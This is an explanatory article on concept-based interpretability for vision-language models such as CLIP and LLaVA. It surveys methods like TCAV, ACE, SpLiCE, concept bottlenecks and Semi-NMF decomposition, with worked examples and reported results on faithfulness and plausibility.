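# Finding Human-Understandable Concepts That Explain the Outputs of Vision-Language Models

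## What has to be explained, and what counts as a concept

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some return a score for how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture in free text. Concept-based explanation tries to account for these outputs using properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "long hair" or "wheelchair", instead of pixels. Such a property counts as a concept only if it also corresponds to something measurable in the model, usually a pattern in its activations (the numbers the network computes at some internal point for a given input).

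### Two kinds of model

A contrastive model scores the match between an image and a text and writes nothing. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector t:

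score(image, text) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP's developers trained both encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine of the N true pairs and lowered the cosine of the N² − N false ones. To classify a photo of a dog, a user writes one caption per candidate label ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), computes the cosines, multiplies them by a learned scale factor and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Training capped the scale factor at 100, and at that value a small difference in cosine produces a large difference in probability. If the dog caption had a cosine of 0.27 and the cat caption 0.23, the softmax would put about 98% on "dog". The wording of the captions also affects the result. The label "boxer" could mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and the developers got good results on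 a pet dataset by adding "a type of pet" to the caption. An explanation of CLIP's output therefore explains a number that depends on the chosen set of captions.

A generative vision-language model reads an image and a prompt and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a common test case. Suppose it receives a photo of a dog on a leash with the prompt "What is in the picture?" and answers "A dog". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the path from photo to word in version 1.5 of the model. The vision encoder, taken from CLIP, divides the photo into 576 patches and produces a vector for each. A connector then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a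 single trained matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's vectors and H is the mapped vectors; version 1.5 uses a small network instead. The mapped vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model ahead of the prompt's tokens, in a single sequence.

The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. At each position in the sequence it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two terms:

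h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at layer l. The attention term a(l) brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and the feed-forward term m(l) comes from a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, here "A". It appends that token to the sequence, runs again, and this time picks "dog".

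The quantity to explain is thus the logit of "dog" at one position, given the photo, the prompt and the word already written. According to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), this dependence on earlier words makes it hard to carry explanation methods over from image classifiers. But the additive form of the residual stream helps, because a researcher can add a vector to the stream at some layer, or subtract one, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model still outputs "dog".

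### Detecting, using and saying

A model has detected a dog in a photo if an observer could tell from its activations that the dog is there. It has used that information if changing the information changes the output. It has mentioned the dog if the word "dog" appears in its text. These do not always occur together. For example, the model may detect a leash and rely on it in writing "dog" without mentioning the leash. It may also write "leash" when there is no leash in the photo, because the two words often appear together in text.

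Neo and colleagues tested directly whether LLaVA 1.5 uses the image tokens covering an object to identify it. They replaced those tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576 tokens, with an average vector. The model then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had named it before, and gave wrong answers to 87% of the specific questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing the few tokens whose vectors are unusually large, which other researchers had suspected held a summary of the whole image, had almost no effect. These figures exclude images in which the model still named the object from its surroundings after the researchers had covered it with noise.

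Whether a concept is detected depends on the method, so a concept that one method misses may still be present. The logit lens, for example, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle-layer vector to see which words the vector is closest to. *LatentLens* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of image tokens in the lower layers of the models it examined were interpretable with the logit lens. It found many more with its own method and concluded that earlier methods had underestimated how interpretable image tokens are.

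The opposite error is to find a concept and assume that it affects the output. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers with probes on its vision encoder, its connector and its language model's output. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used edited photographs, such as an ostrich with three legs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly on 138 of 197 normal images but on only 6 of their edited versions. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar count, a probe could read the true count from a middle layer with high confidence. The researchers then copied the vector at the last prompt position from the run on the edited image into the run on the normal one. This swap had little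 effect on the answer in the middle layers and a clear effect from around layer 27 of 36. The middle-layer result is weaker evidence, because later layers could still draw on the normal photograph's image tokens and overwrite the swapped vector.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such failures are in two models. The researchers asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects and probed the image tokens for the correct answer. They estimate that the needed evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the researchers highlight or obscure the object. In a partial check that supports separating the errors this way, raising the model's attention to the object corrected errors with detected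 evidence at twice the rate of errors without it.

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, showed newer models a marked shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in a second image matched it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the items correctly, while a probe at the position where the model produces its answer reached 64%. Removing the signal the probe was reading, or amplifying it up to four times, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the answer did not depend on that signal. This is the most important of these results for concept-based explanation, because most methods begin by finding structure in activations, and such structure can be readable without explaining anything about the output. All this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because outsiders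 cannot read activations from closed ones.

### From heatmaps to concepts

The older way to explain an output is a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its influence. For "dog", a heatmap might highlight the animal's head, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the shape of the snout, the texture of the fur or the collar, because these occupy much the same pixels. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap marks a region but doesn't explain the mistake. Their method pointed to two concepts, which they read as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in the classifier's pictures of people with shovels.

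Heatmaps also mislead readers about what they do show. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) trained classifiers on pictures with captions printed in them, then removed the captions to check whether each network relied on the caption or on the rest of the picture. In a further test, 50 people looked at heatmaps and rated how much the caption and the rest of the picture had each mattered. They correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study covered only two heatmap methods and three classes, so its result does not necessarily apply to every later method. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, for instance, produces heatmaps for any chosen word a generative model writes, and estimates whether the word depended more on the image or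 on learned language patterns. This is useful, but for a word such as "dog" it still does not identify which property of the dog mattered.

Concepts are meant to supply that name. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) concede that a concept is not easy to define precisely and list three requirements instead: examples of a concept should mean something on their own, they should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be important to the prediction. To illustrate importance, they say that the object itself is necessary for a prediction but the background colour is not. This describes how a classifier ought to work. An explanation has to show whether a given model does depend on the background, so importance has to be measured on the model.

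Kim and colleagues gave concept-based explanation its standard form. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs, then records the model's activations for both sets at one layer. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped examples. For each picture x of a zebra, the method measures how the zebra logit changes as the activation moves slightly along v. This is the dot product of the logit's gradient with v, written S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the activation and h computes the logit from it. The concept's score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times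 with fresh random photographs, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. Thirty pictures were sometimes enough to define a concept, but the user has to think of the concept first.

Ghorbani and colleagues removed that need with ACE, which cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three scales, groups segments with similar activations and scores each group by the method of Kim and colleagues. For the class "basketball", ACE scored the players' jerseys as more important than the ball, which few users would have thought to test for. The researchers then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, uses rectangular crops. It approximates the matrix A of their activations as UWᵀ, with no negative entries in either factor. The columns of W are the concept vectors, and U records how much of each concept every crop contains. One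 crop can thus hold several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single group. Nearly all of this work dealt with image classifiers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that such methods had been applied only to convolutional networks doing classification. A year later, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) was still refining them on that kind of model.

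### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose a method reports that LLaVA wrote "dog" because of "fur", "snout" and "four legs". Most people would find this convincing, but their agreement is very weak evidence that LLaVA used those concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. This system would help users make better decisions even though its explanations would not be faithful.

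Plausibility and faithfulness call for different experiments, and the evaluation of ACE includes both. Participants who had to pick the odd image out of six succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts, against 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is evidence that ACE's groups are coherent, which bears on plausibility. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring concepts from images, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously got right. This bears on faithfulness, though cutting pieces out of a picture also produces images unlike any in the classifier's training data.

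A generative model can also give a plausible explanation of its output in words. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tested such explanations by editing images to change the concepts that models had cited as their reasons. Across 120 examples, it found substantial gaps between the cited reasons and the models' behaviour.

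Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring it an open problem, because researchers rely on stand-in tests that make different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model, task or even a single input, and that seems the only workable standard here. However, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed research published between 2020 and early 2024 on models that combine several kinds of input, and found that most explanations drew on attention weights and that evaluation was largely unsystematic.

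### The steps of the task

Grobrügge and colleagues divide the explanation of a classifier into two stages, finding concepts and scoring their importance. Explaining a vision-language model leaves more choices open and takes seven steps.

1. Fix the output. For CLIP this may be the cosine with one caption or the difference between two captions. For LLaVA it may be the logit of "dog" at one position, or the presence of the word anywhere in the answer. The choice has consequences, since a concept can lower the logit of "dog" without changing the word that the model writes.

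2. Choose a probe set, meaning the images (with or without text) on which to search, and a place to read activations. Photographs of dogs alone will tend to bring out breeds and poses, and a mixed collection will bring out "animal" or "outdoors". Fel and colleagues select images by the model's prediction and not by the correct label, because a set of correct cases would hide the model's mistakes. The place is a layer and a position, such as the image tokens or the last token of the prompt.

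3. Find candidate concepts. One can start from a list of words, break down the activations behind one generated word, or train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a few active units out of many.

4. Name the candidates, usually from the images that activate them most or from the words nearest to them. Names are less stable than they look. When 30 people each described ACE's concepts in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

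5. Test whether each concept matters, by removing or strengthening it and watching the output. A control is essential. Zhang compared each edit with edits of the same size in random directions, without which any change might reflect only the disturbance.

6. Show the result to a person, who needs to be able to look behind a name at the images and the test that support it.

7. Evaluate the whole, either on fixed images with fixed labels or on the text that the model itself writes. Success on the first may not carry over to the second. Nor will either kind of evaluation reveal a concept that the probe set never contained: if no photograph in step 2 shows a leash, "leash" cannot turn up among the reasons for "dog", however much the model relies on it.

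## Starting from a list of words

One way to find concepts is to choose a list of words in advance and measure how much of each concept an image contains. A contrastive model makes this easy because its text encoder places words in the same space as images. The concepts don't need to be named afterwards, since each is already a word, but the explanation can use only words on the list.

### Writing an image as a sum of words

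Bhalla and colleagues gave this approach its best-known form in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (2024). Their method, SpLiCE, uses a vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases from the captions of web images. CLIP's text encoder turns each of them into a vector cⱼ. For an image with vector z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that solve

minimise ‖z − Σ wⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

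The first term is the error in rebuilding the image vector from word vectors. The second is a penalty on the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of words. The condition wⱼ ≥ 0 means that word vectors can only be added, not subtracted. Without it, a photo of a dog might be described partly as "minus cat", and a reader could not tell whether that meant the absence of a cat or the opposite of a cat.

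Suppose the vocabulary contains only "dog" = (1, 0, 0), "puppy" = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "leash" = (0, 1, 0), and the photo's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). All four vectors have length 1, so the photo's cosines with the words are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.60. A ranking by cosine would put "puppy" above "leash". With λ = 0.2, SpLiCE gives "dog" a weight of 0.7, "leash" 0.5 and "puppy" zero. "Puppy" gets no weight because "dog" already covers most of what it could add, while "leash" accounts for a part of the photo that no other word covers. Raising λ to 1.2 also removes "leash" and leaves "dog" at 0.2, so the explanation depends on the choice of λ, which has no correct value.

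Words can also label parts of the model. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) splits CLIP's image vector into a sum of contributions, many of them from attention heads (units that move information between patches). The paper's algorithm, TextSpan, collects one head's contributions over many images. It picks the description from a list whose direction accounts for the most variation in those contributions, removes that direction and repeats. If the chosen descriptions all mention colours, the head probably deals with colour. This label summarises the head's behaviour over many images, so it doesn't show that the head affected the score of a particular image.

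A sum of word vectors captures only part of the information in an image vector. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) used a small version of CLIP to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 61.9% with the original image vectors and 42.9% with SpLiCE's reconstructions. One cause of this loss is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors have different geometries.

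GRACE computes the cosine between the image's vector and each word's vector, and a small trained network scales each cosine by a factor between 0 and 1 to reduce the influence of redundant words. A softmax converts the scaled cosines into weights. To rebuild the image's vector, GRACE sums the weighted word vectors and applies a learned orthogonal matrix, which rotates all the words together and keeps the angles between them. Training does not require exact reconstruction, only that each rebuilt vector be closer to its own original than to other images, and that any two images be as similar after rebuilding as before. On a measure of how well the rebuilt vectors preserve CLIP's original predictions on ImageNet, GRACE scored 60.2 and SpLiCE 51.3, so both lose a good deal.

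The main evidence that GRACE's words make sense to people comes from ConVisBench, a set of 610 video pairs. People rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity in action, subjects, objects, location and order of events. Peirone and colleagues predicted similarity from the distance between the two videos' concept weights. The rank correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.563 for GRACE and 0.509 for SpLiCE, though SpLiCE did better on objects. A standard similarity score from the same video encoder, which doesn't use concepts, reached 0.517. GRACE's advantage depends on its vocabulary, since its correlation fell to 0.510 with 700 words instead of 2,139.

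Decompositions that agree better with human ratings can also be less faithful to the encoder. When the researchers left the word vectors untouched, the correlation with human ratings was 0.539 and the score for preserving the encoder's predictions on a video test was 67. When they allowed any linear map, the correlation fell to 0.483 and the score rose to 80. GRACE's orthogonal matrix is a compromise between the two. Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal relation between the decomposition and the model's behaviour on downstream tasks, and add that no earlier method tested on ConVisBench had done so either. In their ImageNet results, for example, the strongest word for the class "rickshaw" was "tokyo", but one cannot tell from the weights whether CLIP relies on signs of Tokyo to recognise a rickshaw or the photographs merely contain them.

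### Choosing words that CLIP can see

Prompts often attach a concept to the name of a class, as in "California gull, which has gray back and wings". This can spoil the measurement of the concept, because the bird's name alone could produce a high CLIP score. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine image collections. On CUB, a collection of 200 kinds of bird, CLIP's accuracy was 63.1% with names alone, 63.5% with names and fitting descriptions, and 62.1% with names and randomly shuffled descriptions. With descriptions alone it was 5.3%. Descriptions mattered more on ImageNet, where fitting ones gave 75.0% and shuffled ones 70.1%, but there too most of the accuracy came from the names.

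The collapse without names does not prove that CLIP is blind to visual properties, since the descriptions came from a language model and some of them, such as "a nocturnal bird", are hard to see in any photograph. Zang and colleagues therefore built a better list. They extracted objects from three million image captions and asked a language model which visual features distinguish each object. They then pooled the answers, so that "spiky" could apply to many things and not only to a durian. To rank the candidates they used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

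I(c) = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here x is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and concept c, and y is 1 if the language model labels c as relevant to the object in the caption and 0 otherwise. "White belly" scores high because CLIP tends to find it in the images where the language model labels it as relevant. "Fish-eating" scores low. The measure is also high if the two models consistently give opposite results, so a high value alone does not prove that CLIP recognises the concept.

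To have people judge the concepts, Zang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the concept scores and took the three or five concepts that contributed most to each correct prediction. Precision was the share of these concepts that described the image, and thoroughness was the share of the important visible concepts that they covered. Three annotators judged each item, and any two agreed about 69% of the time. Annotators rated the new list higher than two earlier methods, LaBo and LM4CV. LaBo selects from descriptions written by a language model, while LM4CV learns directions in CLIP's space and assigns each the nearest description. On the birds, the new list reached a precision of 67.3% and a thoroughness of 71.0%, against 24.2% and 27.0% for concepts picked at random from the language model's suggestions.

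The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP's last projection layer to align images and concepts more closely, and tested whether the benefit extended to categories not used in fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage-point change in each rating. "In domain" means testing on unseen categories from the same collection, and "across domains" means fine-tuning on ImageNet and testing on the bird images.

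| Method | Precision, in domain | Thoroughness, in domain | Precision, across domains | Thoroughness, across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | +5.8 | +7.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| LM4CV | +4.5 | +6.4 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Zang and colleagues | +7.9 | +10.4 | +10.3 | +13.9 |

The results probably differ across domains because LaBo and LM4CV choose a separate set of concepts for each collection, so little of what the model learns on one applies to the next. These gains are for a modified CLIP, however, so the ratings from before fine-tuning are more relevant to explaining the original model.

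### Predictions that must pass through named concepts

The linear classifier in that study is an example of a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The model first turns an image into a list of concept scores, and then computes its prediction from those scores alone:

prediction = the class with the largest entry in W_F · W_C · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the encoder's vector for image x, W_C turns it into concept scores, and W_F holds the weight of each concept for each class. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class. SpLiCE describes a vector computed by an existing model, whereas a bottleneck creates a new predictor in which the concept scores necessarily affect the output, although a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

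*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves that a linear classifier on random "concepts" can approximate any linear classifier on the encoder's vector. Suppose the vector has d numbers and W_C has k rows of random values. If the original classifier has weights u, a classifier on the random concepts can copy it with an expected squared error of at most λₘₐₓ(1 − k/d)‖u‖², where λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the encoder's vectors in any direction. Once k reaches d, the error is zero because the final layer can undo the random mixing, so the random rows could be labelled "striped" and "furry" with no loss of accuracy.

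To remedy this, Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each decision may use. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using about five concepts per decision. LM4CV classified 3.8% of ImageNet correctly and LaBo 24.3%. Both had scored above 83% in the study by Zang and colleagues, which allowed 1,000 concepts and used a larger encoder. The smaller encoder cannot explain most of the drop, because Srivastava and colleagues' model reached 59.7% with the same encoder and the same limit.

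The design of Shi and colleagues replaces the fixed class weights with a second bottleneck for text, so a user can type any caption and not only choose from trained classes. One layer turns the image into concept scores I and another turns the caption into concept scores T. The model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two lists concept by concept and adds up the five largest products:

score = e^τ · Σ top-5(I ⊙ T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

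where τ is a learned scale. Every score is thus a sum of five named terms. In one misclassified photo, the model answered "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the photo showed no such sign. Setting that concept to zero in the caption's list corrected the answer.

Two tests measured whether the top concepts determine the prediction. The sufficiency test keeps only the top concepts, and the removal test deletes them. As a control, each test was repeated with the same number of concepts chosen at random from those that supported the prediction. The full models were right on 81.7% of the ImageNet images and 76.5% of the bird images.

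| Accuracy with three concepts kept or removed | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Top three kept | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Random three kept | 54.9% | 57.2% |
| Top three removed | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Random three removed | 47.8% | 27.2% |

These results are strong, and the control is demanding because each prediction uses only about ten concepts. However, the results follow partly from the design, since a model that adds up five products should do well when it keeps the largest three. The tests confirm that the listed terms drive the score, but they don't show whether the term called "white belly" responds to white bellies.

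The evidence that the model's concepts match their names is weaker. For 60 bird concepts, GPT-4o judged that the name fitted 67% of the images with the highest scores and 31% of randomly chosen ones. The training labels partly explain the mismatch. They came from an object detector that looked only for concepts a language model had listed for the image's class, and training treated every other concept as absent. When people checked a sample of high-scoring concepts from outside those lists, they found 73% of them in the images. In a user study on ImageNet, participants found this model's explanations more relevant than SpLiCE's in 55% of cases when both used a general vocabulary, and in 65% when Shi and colleagues had adapted theirs to ImageNet.

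Most bottleneck models assign concepts to the image as a whole, so a score for "grass" may come from anywhere in the image, including a cow, since cows often stand on grass. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ties concepts to regions by computing them separately for each patch. CLIP learned to match words with whole images, so its patch vectors are noisy. To reduce this noise, the method first averages the vectors of patches that a second vision model represents similarly. It then learns 8,192 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, allowing about 12 to be active per patch, and uses the word list only afterward, to name the concepts.

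CFM uses relations between concepts to name them. If "turtle" is active on nearly every patch where a narrower concept is active, CFM treats "turtle" as the parent and adds its vector to the narrower concept's vector before looking for the nearest word. Without this step, a vector that encodes only what distinguishes a leatherback from other turtles may be closest to an unrelated word. Annotators rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. CFM achieved 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 80.2% achieved by a linear classifier on CLIP's ordinary vectors.

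Wittenmayer and colleagues also connected CFM to a language model and trained the pair to write captions. When they deleted the concept "cake" for one picture, the caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink. This links named concepts to free text, but the evidence for such edits consists of selected examples, and the captioner was a new model trained on CFM's concepts.

### Matching the image or moving the prediction

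Most of the methods above pick words by how well they match the image. But a word can match the image and still have had no effect on the output, or have worked against it. In the earlier example, suppose the output to explain is CLIP's cosine of 0.8 between the photo and a caption whose vector equals that of "dog". "Leash" matches the photo, with a cosine of 0.6, but removing it from the photo's vector would leave (0.8, 0, 0), which has the same direction as "dog", so the score would rise to 1.

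Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, rank words by influence instead. Their method, FaithTrace, explains ordinary image classifiers that have never seen text, with CLIP as a bridge. An affine map h (a matrix plus a constant) translates the classifier's vector z into CLIP's image space. For a candidate text t, the method finds the direction in which z must move for h(z) to become more similar to t, and scales it to length 1. The influence of t on class c is then

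influence = ∇g_c(z) · v̂, where v is the gradient of cos(h(z), t) with respect to z, and v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Here g_c is the logit of class c. A positive derivative means that a small step toward the phrase raises the logit. Kim and colleagues used the same derivative for their concept activation vectors, but they got the direction from a set of example photographs instead of a phrase.

The table applies the formula to the three-word example, with CLIP's own image vector and no translation needed. Cosine and influence put the words in the same order, but the influence of "leash" is negative:

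| Word | Cosine with the photo | SpLiCE weight (λ = 0.2) | Influence on the "dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.60 |
| puppy | 0.64 | 0 | +0.37 |
| leash | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

"Leash" belongs in SpLiCE's output if the aim is to describe the photo, but it is wrong as a reason for the "dog" score. "Puppy", which SpLiCE leaves out, would raise that score.

In real classifiers, similarity and influence often disagree. Yamauchi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and about 130 candidate descriptions for each prediction. When they chose the description most similar to the picture, a step toward it lowered the predicted class's logit in 35% to 49% of cases across five classifiers. When they chose by influence, the rate was 1% to 4%. The first result is the important one. The second is not very informative, because choosing by influence means picking the description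 with the highest value of the quantity that the test measures.

Ranking by influence is also more useful for finding mistakes. One classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. The most similar description was "bird in motion", which would fit almost any bird. The most influential was "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. However, the derivative only describes a very small step, and the direction is only as good as the translation into CLIP's space. A positive influence shows that adding more of a concept would help the prediction, but it doesn't show that the concept was present and that the classifier used it.

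### What the list leaves out

No ranking method can find a word that isn't on the list. If "leash" were missing from the three-word vocabulary, SpLiCE would explain the photo as "dog", still with a weight of 0.7. The squared error would rise from 0.02 to 0.37, which indicates that something is missing but not what it is. With a larger vocabulary, the result could be more misleading, because a neighbouring word such as "rope" might replace "leash" and leave only a small error.

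With SpLiCE's general vocabulary and no training on the target images, the model of Shi and colleagues identified 36.3% of the birds in CUB, while CLIP itself identified 62.3%. On everyday objects in CIFAR-10, the two were within a percentage point. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack words for the markings that separate one bird species from another. Accuracy on the birds rose to 75.0% with a vocabulary written for them, but the model had also been trained on pictures of birds, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new vocabulary alone.

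If a language model generates the list, the explanation depends on the words the model produces. Shi and colleagues generated a vocabulary for the same 100 classes five times. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, counting concepts as the same if their meanings were close enough. The average overlap between two runs was 0.48. Two users who follow the same procedure could therefore get noticeably different explanations of the same prediction, with no sign of a problem.

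Relations are harder to capture than objects, even when the list contains them. Shi and colleagues got their training labels from a detector that was tested on pairs of phrases, one correct and one false, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". The detector scored the correct phrase higher in 54% of pairs, little better than chance, and accepted 97% of the false phrases. A concept named after a relation may therefore respond only to the objects involved.

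The approach also needs a text encoder that maps words into the same space as the vector to be explained. CLIP provides one for its image vector. No such encoder exists for the vectors inside LLaVA's language model, where the word "dog" forms over many layers, and the logit lens is only a partial substitute.

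## Breaking down the model's representation of one generated word

CoX-LMM, a method by Parekh and colleagues, looks for recurring directions in the vectors inside a language model, without needing a text encoder for those vectors. It analyzes one word at a time. The user picks a word such as "dog", collects the model's activations from photos for which it wrote that word, and breaks them down into a small set of concept vectors. The user needs no word list because the names come afterwards.

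### From captions to a matrix

Parekh and colleagues worked mainly with DePALM, a captioning model in which a connector links CLIP's image encoder to the 32-layer language model OPT-6.7B. The connector compresses each image into 10 image tokens, and it is the only part that training changed. The photos came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each with five human-written captions. The procedure for "dog" is as follows.

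1. Let the model caption the photos, and keep those where "dog" occurs both in the model's caption and in a reference caption. This left 3,693 training photos. The rule makes the concepts easier to read, but it also discards every photo for which the model wrote "dog" by mistake.

2. In each caption, find the first position at which the model outputs "dog" and record the residual stream there, at a late layer. If the caption begins "a black dog", this is the position where the model reads "black" and predicts "dog". The vector has 4,096 numbers.

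3. Stack the vectors as the columns of a matrix Z, with one column per photo.

4. Approximate Z by a product UV. Each of the K columns of U is a concept vector, and V records how much of each concept every photo contains.

The last step solves

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ Σ Vₖⱼ, with every Vₖⱼ ≥ 0 and every ‖uₖ‖ ≤ 1

where uₖ is the k-th column of U, and λ was 1 throughout. The objective combines an error and a penalty, as in SpLiCE, but SpLiCE takes its vectors from a vocabulary, while here the optimisation learns them along with the weights. The limit on the length of uₖ closes a loophole, since the optimiser could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the concept vectors longer and the weights smaller. The name of this technique is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or Semi-NMF: the weights in V can't be negative, but the entries of U can.

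Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers, and the method had found u₁ = (0.6, −0.8) for "black" and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6) for "long hair". If a photo of a black, long-haired dog has the vector (2, −1), that vector equals 2u₁ + u₂. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers each weight by 0.5, leaving 1.5 for "black" and 0.5 for "long hair".

Three older techniques would handle this photo less well. Plain NMF, which CRAFT uses, also forbids negative entries in U, and no sum of such vectors can produce the −1. One could transform the activations to remove their negative values, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this may distort the structure of the activation space. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative values everywhere but requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular, which real properties of dogs need not be. It also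 allows negative weights, which are as ambiguous here as they would be in SpLiCE. K-means sorts the photos into K groups and represents each group by its average, so it would have to assign the dog to either "black" or "long hair", though both apply.

### Pictures and words for each concept

Each concept vector gets five photos and a set of words. The photos are those with the largest weights for that concept. To find the words, the method applies the logit lens, which multiplies the concept vector uₖ by the unembedding matrix. It then takes the 15 highest-scoring tokens and drops those that are very short, not English or function words.

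With K = 20, the concepts for "dog" included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, small or puppy-like dogs, dogs playing or running, herds, and dogs with cats. One concept stood for hot dogs, which share the token "dog" with the animal. To explain a new photo, the method keeps U fixed and solves only for the weights. For one test photo, "long hair", "small/puppy" and "black/white" were all active.

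Parekh and colleagues chose K = 20 concepts because 20 was generally the smallest number that cut the squared reconstruction error by at least half, compared with using no concepts. These concepts may therefore leave nearly half of the squared size of the activations unexplained.

The researchers labelled about 160 test photos by hand to check four concepts. They counted a concept as active if its weight exceeded half its maximum. The "hot dog" concept was active only on hot dogs, and 93% of the photos that activated "black dog" showed one. The figure was 76% for "brown/orange dog" and 50% for "bulldog", because "bulldog" also responded to toy dogs. The top five pictures for "bulldog" included toy dogs, so a careful user could have noticed this. But the pictures and words for "brown/orange dog" gave no sign that it sometimes responded to dark dogs. The check measures only false alarms, so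 the "black dog" concept could miss most black dogs and still score well.

A concept found this way may also come from the caption instead of the picture. When the model predicts the second word of "hot dog", it has already written "hot", and the vector at that position can carry this information. In a small, relevant experiment, Parekh and colleagues applied the method to image tokens, which come before the caption and can't contain information from it. They used 1,752 photos in which an image token decoded to "dog". Six of the 12 concepts they show resembled concepts from the text position. This suggests that some of the structure comes from the picture, though they compared the concepts by eye.

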